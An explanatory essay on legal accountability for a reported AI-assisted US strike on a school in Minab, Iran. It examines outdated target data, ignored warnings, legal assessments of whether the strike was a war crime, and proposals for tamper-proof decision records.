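According to CNN's sources, the databases used for the Minab strike displayed warnings that data was old. Even a warning that appeared on every record could matter legally, because commanders who saw it and went ahead did so knowing the data was old.

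A list's error rate matters for recklessness, which means knowing of a substantial risk and taking it without good reason. In the invented list of 1,000 ten-year-old records, 96 were wrong, so a commander who knew the error rate would be taking about a 1 in 10 chance of hitting the wrong kind of place with each strike. If each record on a better list had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, few people would call one strike from it reckless, but 1,000 strikes would carry a 63 per cent chance of at least one such mistake. The law applies to each attack, while a commander may approve hundreds at once. No treaty gives a percentage at which a risk becomes substantial.

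A database might store a warning that a record is old while the targeting tool leaves the warning off the commander's screen. The commander may then not know the record's age. If that were a complete excuse, an armed force could protect its commanders from blame by telling them less. Investigators would have to find out who designed the display, what that person knew about its use, and whether the commander had reason to ask how old the record was.

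Gbele argues that the duty to verify covers the tool as well as the target, so commanders must assess how reliable an AI-assisted system is before relying on it. This builds on older law. A report on NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, written for the international tribunal that tried crimes from the Yugoslav wars, said that commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets. A commander who never asks whether the screen shows a record's age has neglected part of that duty.

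Too many warnings cause a different problem. A developer might put a warning on nearly every target so that any later mistake has one attached. If most of those warnings marked correct labels, as the frequent warning in the earlier example did, a commander would have to override them all day. An investigator who saw only one override could then mistake an ordinary act for a reckless one.

### Who could know, and who could act?

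The approving commander can see the warnings that reach the screen and knows roughly how long the staff spent on the list. The commander can also delay a strike or ask for a new image, which few others can do, but usually can't know what a particular building looks like now unless somebody tells them.

An analyst may know that the data is bad but have no power to stop a decision based on it. It is hard to blame the analyst who reportedly noted the school in 2019, but it would be easier to blame one who saw a playground and didn't record it.

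The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees the database, so it could know how many records were overdue for checking without knowing about any planned strike. It could also have locked overdue records. But it did not choose the targets, and Just Security explains that the agency is not solely responsible for making sure a target is lawful. Targeting officers, military lawyers and the commander share that responsibility. A lawyer who reviewed the Minab file using the old label would probably not have found the mistake.

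Developers know how their software handles old dates and what their tests showed. In *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, Bo (2026) writes that platforms like Maven let planners choose datasets and have functions that flag the age of data and prompt further checks. If so, officers who set them up badly would have failed to take feasible precautions. But Maven reportedly raised no alert about the school, and CENTCOM and Palantir added checks for inconsistencies only after the strike, so it is unclear which functions the February version had. If officers had switched off a working age flag, most of the fault would be theirs. If there was no flag, investigators would need to know whether anyone had asked for one and what Palantir had told users about its absence.

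The state has the widest knowledge and control, since it answers for all its agencies and sets their budgets. It can be responsible under international law even if no court finds an individual guilty. Rona lists compensation and restitution among the possible remedies but thinks criminal and state accountability for Minab are both unlikely.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People are normally responsible only for what they can foresee and control. The developers of a learning machine can't fully predict what it will do after training, and its operators can't control what it has learned. When it causes harm, it may be unfair to hold anyone responsible.

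For a decision-support tool, the argument would be that the commander cannot inspect the model and the developer does not choose the target. The usual reply is that existing law already gives both of them duties. Relying on a tool one can't assess is a human choice, and so is approving a strike without looking at a recent photograph. This reply seems right for Minab, where the reported faults were an old label, an unread note and warnings that commanders bypassed, all of which can be judged without understanding a neural network.

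The reply is weaker on punishment. Most serious crimes require one person to have the guilty knowledge, and at Minab that knowledge seems to have been divided. The analyst knew about the school but presumably not about a strike seven years later. Commanders knew about the strike, and reportedly about the age of the data, but there is no public evidence that they knew about the school. A court can't combine what two people knew to convict one of them. This problem is older than AI, but a tool that passes records between more people and programs can make it worse.

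*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) describes Minab as a structural problem, in which fast systems turn outdated intelligence into decisions and leave fewer chances to verify it. Rona adds, plausibly but without measurements, that people take less care when others share the blame. EconoTimes reports that retired General David Petraeus said in October he believes a human made the final decision. Even if he is right, it is still unclear how much blame belongs to people who acted earlier.

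### How have lawyers judged the Minab strike?

A strike can break the law without being a war crime, and even if it is a war crime, there may not be enough evidence to convict a particular person. Just Security's March analysis treats these questions separately. In *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) also separate them, examining whether the strike broke the law and leaving American accountability for *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*.

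In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. According to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, the mission found that failing to update the databases and confirm the target was "more than mere negligence". In its view, the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly.

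| Author | Did the attack break the rule against targeting civilians? | Did the attackers take enough precautions? | Was it a war crime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just Security, March | Yes on its face, though the US allows for reasonable good faith | Hard to reconcile with "everything feasible" | Unlikely under the International Criminal Court's statute |
| Rona, March | Doubtful if the mistake was in good faith | Almost certainly not | Not clearly under international law, but yes under US law |
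| Boothby, March | Apparently | A matter for the inquiry | Only if the attackers had the required intent and knowledge |
| Bo, March | The school was the direct object of the attack | No, the failures were serious | Possibly, since gross failures can be evidence of intent or recklessness |
| UN mission, September | It was an indiscriminate attack | No | Reasonable grounds to believe so |

Just Security and Rona disagree about distinction, the rule that attackers may aim only at military targets. Just Security applies it mainly according to what the building was, while Rona applies it according to what the attackers believed. The disagreement matters little here because both find a failure of precautions.

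The disagreement about what mental state a war crime requires has larger consequences. Just Security relies on the International Criminal Court's statute, which generally requires intent and knowledge, so even gross negligence is not enough. Other courts have accepted less. For example, the Yugoslavia tribunal ruled in the case of General Stanislav Galić, who commanded the siege of Sarajevo, that reckless attacks on civilians could count as wilful. According to Rona, the International Criminal Court has no jurisdiction over Minab anyway, because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it.

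The term "indiscriminate" covers attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, so it can apply even to a precise missile strike. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission found the school building was the intended point of impact. The mission appears to apply the term to firing at a building whose status nobody had confirmed. Rona wrote in March that the charge normally fits attackers who do not care what they hit. Rona's later *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026) says the mission's report should have said more to make its case convincing. The report is not legally binding, and the White House and State Department rejected it.

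The mission also found that "the US" was aware of the risk, but that finding is about a state, and a prosecutor would have to prove what a named person knew. Just Security wrote in March that commanders were unlikely to be criminally responsible for their subordinates' acts without evidence that somebody had specifically warned them of the misclassification. Four months later CNN reported the warnings about old data. This is stronger evidence than Just Security had, but someone warned that a record is old has not been told that the building is a school.

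Just Security considers dereliction of duty, an offence under American military law, a more realistic charge. Prosecutors would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. They would not have to show intent to hit a school, but they would have to connect the failure to one person. The offence covers only people in uniform, so prosecutors could not use it against a civilian official or a Palantir engineer.

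Rona thinks American law goes further. The US War Crimes Act includes a 1907 rule that attackers must take "all necessary steps" to spare, as far as possible, buildings devoted to religion, art, science or charity. Rona argues that this rule can cover a school, but schools are not on the list, so a court would first have to accept that reading. If it did, there would be no time limit on prosecuting war crimes that kill, because the Act allows the death penalty for them. Rona also expects the people who set the policies to be at greater legal risk than those who fired the missiles, since subordinates would generally be liable only if they knew their orders were unlawful.

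The US military has tended to treat such cases as matters of discipline. After it struck a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital and killed 42 staff and patients, it disciplined sixteen service members but decided that no war crime had taken place, according to *Mistakes in War* (2024).

Boothby adds that Iran appears to have broken its own duty to protect civilians by locating a school so close to a military compound. Under the protocol he applies, one side's violations do not release the other from its duties towards civilians, so such a breach would not excuse a failure to verify. His criticism of Iran would be much weaker if the mayor of Minab is right that the base had long been closed.

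Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that the law of armed conflict is badly suited to giving the public quick answers after an attack kills civilians. Those answers depend heavily on what individuals knew and did before the attack, which outsiders can rarely see. How quickly investigators can find out depends largely on the records that people and software kept.

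### Following a decision through several systems

Singh, Cobbe and Norval use the term "decision provenance" for the history needed to establish who is responsible. It covers the inputs to a decision, the decision itself, and what followed from it, across all the connected systems involved. For a target record, it shows where the record came from, as ordinary provenance does, and also who used it and what they did as a result.

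The part of this history that shows where the data went is useful as soon as somebody finds a mistake. Suppose a patrol discovers that the walled compound is now a clinic. Staff could trace the bad record and find that two other strike plans used it, that an ally received it in a daily summary, and that engineers used the old photograph to retrain a model. They could then correct all four before anyone else relied on the label. Without this history, they would have to ask every possible user.

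Singh and colleagues want the history to include design as well as use. For the compound, it would show who connected the tool to the target database and who decided not to show the age of records on the map. These choices may come months before a strike and affect thousands of targets.

Bo worries that the opacity of AI models could seriously hamper investigators. Singh and colleagues point out that legal transparency usually requires knowing which organisations took part and broadly what the system did with the data, so investigators often don't need to know how the model works inside. Its inner workings might matter if it misread a blurred photograph, but an ordinary log could show that it loaded a label from 2016.

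Singh and colleagues developed the idea mainly with data-protection law in mind, under which regulators can audit a company and fine it heavily. People in a building that an army mistakes for a barracks have no comparable right to see their data. Singh and colleagues also accept that technology can supply evidence but cannot by itself make anyone accountable.

### What should a decision record contain?

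A decision record keeps the data, model version, warnings, overrides and approvals behind one decision. Boothby's list of questions for the Minab inquiry is a good guide to what the record should contain, because an investigator should be able to answer those questions from the record without relying on anyone's memory.

| What the record holds | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|
| The exact version of each data record, when somebody last observed the site, and when somebody last revalidated the record | Why the staff thought the target was military |
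| Sources that staff searched, and available sources that they did not | Whether information about a school was within reach |
| The software and model version, its settings and the datasets in use | Whether the tool worked as its testers had approved it |
| Each warning, who saw it, and how many other targets had the same one | What each person knew, and whether the warning was unusual |
| Each override, with the person's name and reason | Whether anyone resolved the doubt or only dismissed it |
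| The estimate of civilian harm | Whether the staff expected anyone to be inside |
| The approver's name and authority, and the time | Who decided, and how long they had |
| Aim point, launch times and any later checks | Whether anyone reassessed the target between missiles |

The last row is relevant to Minab because Just Security describes three strikes on the compound and asks whether anyone looked at the effects of the first before releasing the others.

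For the compound, part of the record might read:

> At 06:10, the approving officer was shown version 3 of the record, which labeled the target a barracks, last observed in May 2016. It carried a warning to revalidate before use. The same warning appeared on 640 of today's 1,000 targets. A new image was possible in 40 minutes, but nobody requested one. At 06:12, the warning was overridden, with "time" recorded as the reason.

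An investigator could learn from these few lines that the officer saw the warning, had a practical way to check, and took two minutes. The 640 other warnings point to a wider problem, which an inquiry into this officer alone would miss.

When staff record a decision to proceed despite a warning, the reason is the easiest part to fill in badly. If they can choose "operational necessity" from a menu, they will probably choose it every time. A supervisor could check for identical reasons across many targets, and the software could require staff to note what evidence, if any, resolved the problem behind the warning.

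The record should also include cases where a commander heeded a warning and cancelled a strike. Together with later checks of the sites, these entries would show how often each kind of warning was right, which a headquarters needs to know to calculate that warning's likelihood ratio. If staff recorded only disasters, nearly every overridden warning would look correct.

### Who should keep the log?

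Fairweather, Wittner and colleagues (2020) considered this problem in medicine in *Non-repudiable provenance for clinical decision support systems*. The owner of a hospital tool usually wants good records to show that it follows proper practice. But once a recommendation has harmed a patient, the owner has a motive to change or destroy the records. Fairweather and colleagues therefore require that the owner not be the only party storing the evidence.

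They wanted the records to be non-repudiable, meaning that whoever created one cannot later deny having done so. Their prototype works in three steps:

1. A program logs every action in building a recommendation's history, in order and with the time.
2. A second program turns each entry into evidence, with a digital signature and a timestamp from a trusted outside party.
3. It sends a representation of this evidence to a separate notary service.

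If the owner later changes an entry, it will no longer match what the notary holds. The outside timestamp also prevents the owner from backdating an entry written after the harm.

An officer could still claim that an intruder with a stolen key had approved the strike. To prevent this, Fairweather and colleagues require special hardware to protect the keys and set a period in which a key's owner must report a theft. After that period, earlier signatures count as valid. In a headquarters, this would stop an officer from disowning an approval by reporting a stolen key for the first time when an inquiry begins a year later.

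In the clinical scheme, the patient can also check the evidence and keep a copy. Nobody can give the people at a target a copy of the targeting file, so another independent party, such as an inspector general outside the command, has to take the patient's place.

The events after Minab show why an outside copy of the records matters. The Pentagon opened what Lawfare describes as a commander-directed fact-finding inquiry, led by a general from outside the chain of command of the people involved. Boothby lists this kind of independence among the requirements for a proper inquiry. But lawmakers said that CENTCOM, the command under investigation, had held the first version of the report since April. There is no public evidence that anyone there altered a record, but an outside copy would let others check.

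Even a log that no one can alter can contain a false entry, so investigators still have to compare its entries with the original image and what witnesses say.

### Secrecy, storage and blame

The command can keep some information secret even when an outside inspector holds the evidence. It could send the inspector only the hash code of each record. The inspector would learn nothing about the target but could later check whether the record was genuine. However, if the command destroyed the record, the inspector couldn't recover it from the hash. A safer scheme would give the inspector a complete encrypted copy and divide the key between two offices, so that neither could read it alone.

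Investigators would still need clearance to read the files. Boothby wants an inquiry to examine all the information, whatever its classification, and then publish its findings and reasoning as far as national security allows. A headquarters could make this easier by storing facts about its own process, such as a record's age and whether anyone overrode a warning, separately from details about spies and satellites.

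Storage is a smaller obstacle. If each decision relies on 20 images of 50 megabytes, a thousand decisions a day would require a terabyte, or about 365 terabytes a year, which a large armed force can afford. Long video recordings would take much more. Saving only a link to each image would take almost no space, but the link is useless if the archive deletes the image. Fairweather and colleagues recommend fixing a retention period in advance because unlimited storage is likely to be expensive. If Rona is right that prosecutors face no time limit, that period should be decades.

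A more serious danger is that detailed records will lead investigators to blame the last person who approved the decision. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. The log shows who gave the approval and exactly when, while the decision to leave fixed sites until last may survive only as a remark in a meeting. Investigators who start from the log will therefore find the colonel's signature first. The record should link to earlier decisions about staffing, what to check first and what the software displays, and name the people who made them.

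Logging may also lead some officers to avoid opening warnings, because opening one would prove that they knew about a risk. The log should therefore record warnings that were available but unread, and the software could block approval until someone has read them. Armed forces could also promise not to punish people who promptly report their own honest mistakes, as aviation safety schemes often do. The promise should not cover anyone who knowingly takes a serious risk with civilians' lives.

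### What do current rules require?

No treaty deals specifically with the data behind military decision-support tools. States have instead adopted principles and internal policies, which mostly cover how they develop AI and contain less about recording individual decisions.

| Rule | What it says about data and traceability | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, launched in 2023 | Data sources and documentation should be transparent to, and auditable by, a state's own defence personnel | Political commitment by the states that endorse it |
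| NATO's Principles of Responsible Use, from its 2021 AI strategy, which it revised in 2024 | AI should be understandable and traceable, and humans should remain accountable | Political commitment by NATO members |
| Britain's JSP 936, issued in 2024 | Defence organisations must appoint senior officers responsible for AI and manage its risks throughout a system's life | Mandatory within the Ministry of Defence |
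| The Pentagon's AI principles, from 2020 | AI should be traceable, with auditable data sources and documentation | Internal policy |
| UN General Assembly resolution on military AI, from December 2024 | International law applies at every stage of a system's life | Not legally binding |

The 2023 declaration comes closest to requiring usable data records, but the only auditors it mentions are a state's own personnel, so an armed force could comply fully without letting outsiders see anything. The Pentagon's "traceable" principle is mainly about whether staff understand a system and how developers made it, so a tool could meet that standard without recording which warnings a particular commander saw at a given time.

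JSP 936 names people who must answer for AI inside each organisation. This makes it harder for everyone to assume somebody else was in charge, although a senior officer responsible for a whole organisation's AI will not know about every record.

American targeting doctrine is more specific about data than any of these principles. According to Just Security, the doctrine requires current target data and does not let officers simply accept an old label from a database. CENTCOM was therefore already subject to this rule, and its officers should have caught the mistake at Minab if they had followed it. The House defence bill for 2027 would also bring many decision-support tools under the Pentagon's AI policy. But Defense Secretary Hegseth has promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" to military AI, and some officials may count record-keeping among them.

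The UN talks have moved slowly. After the 2024 resolution, the General Assembly called for informal exchanges among states in Geneva during 2026. A separate group there has spent years on autonomous weapons, a topic that excludes most tools that only advise a human. States could find it easier to agree to preserve decision records than to agree to a ban, because they could keep the contents secret.

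Standing instructions cited by Just Security already require American forces to report and investigate possible violations of the law of war. That duty starts with an incident, and by then someone may have updated the software or corrected a label in the database. Investigators can reconstruct what the commander saw only if somebody saved it before the strike.
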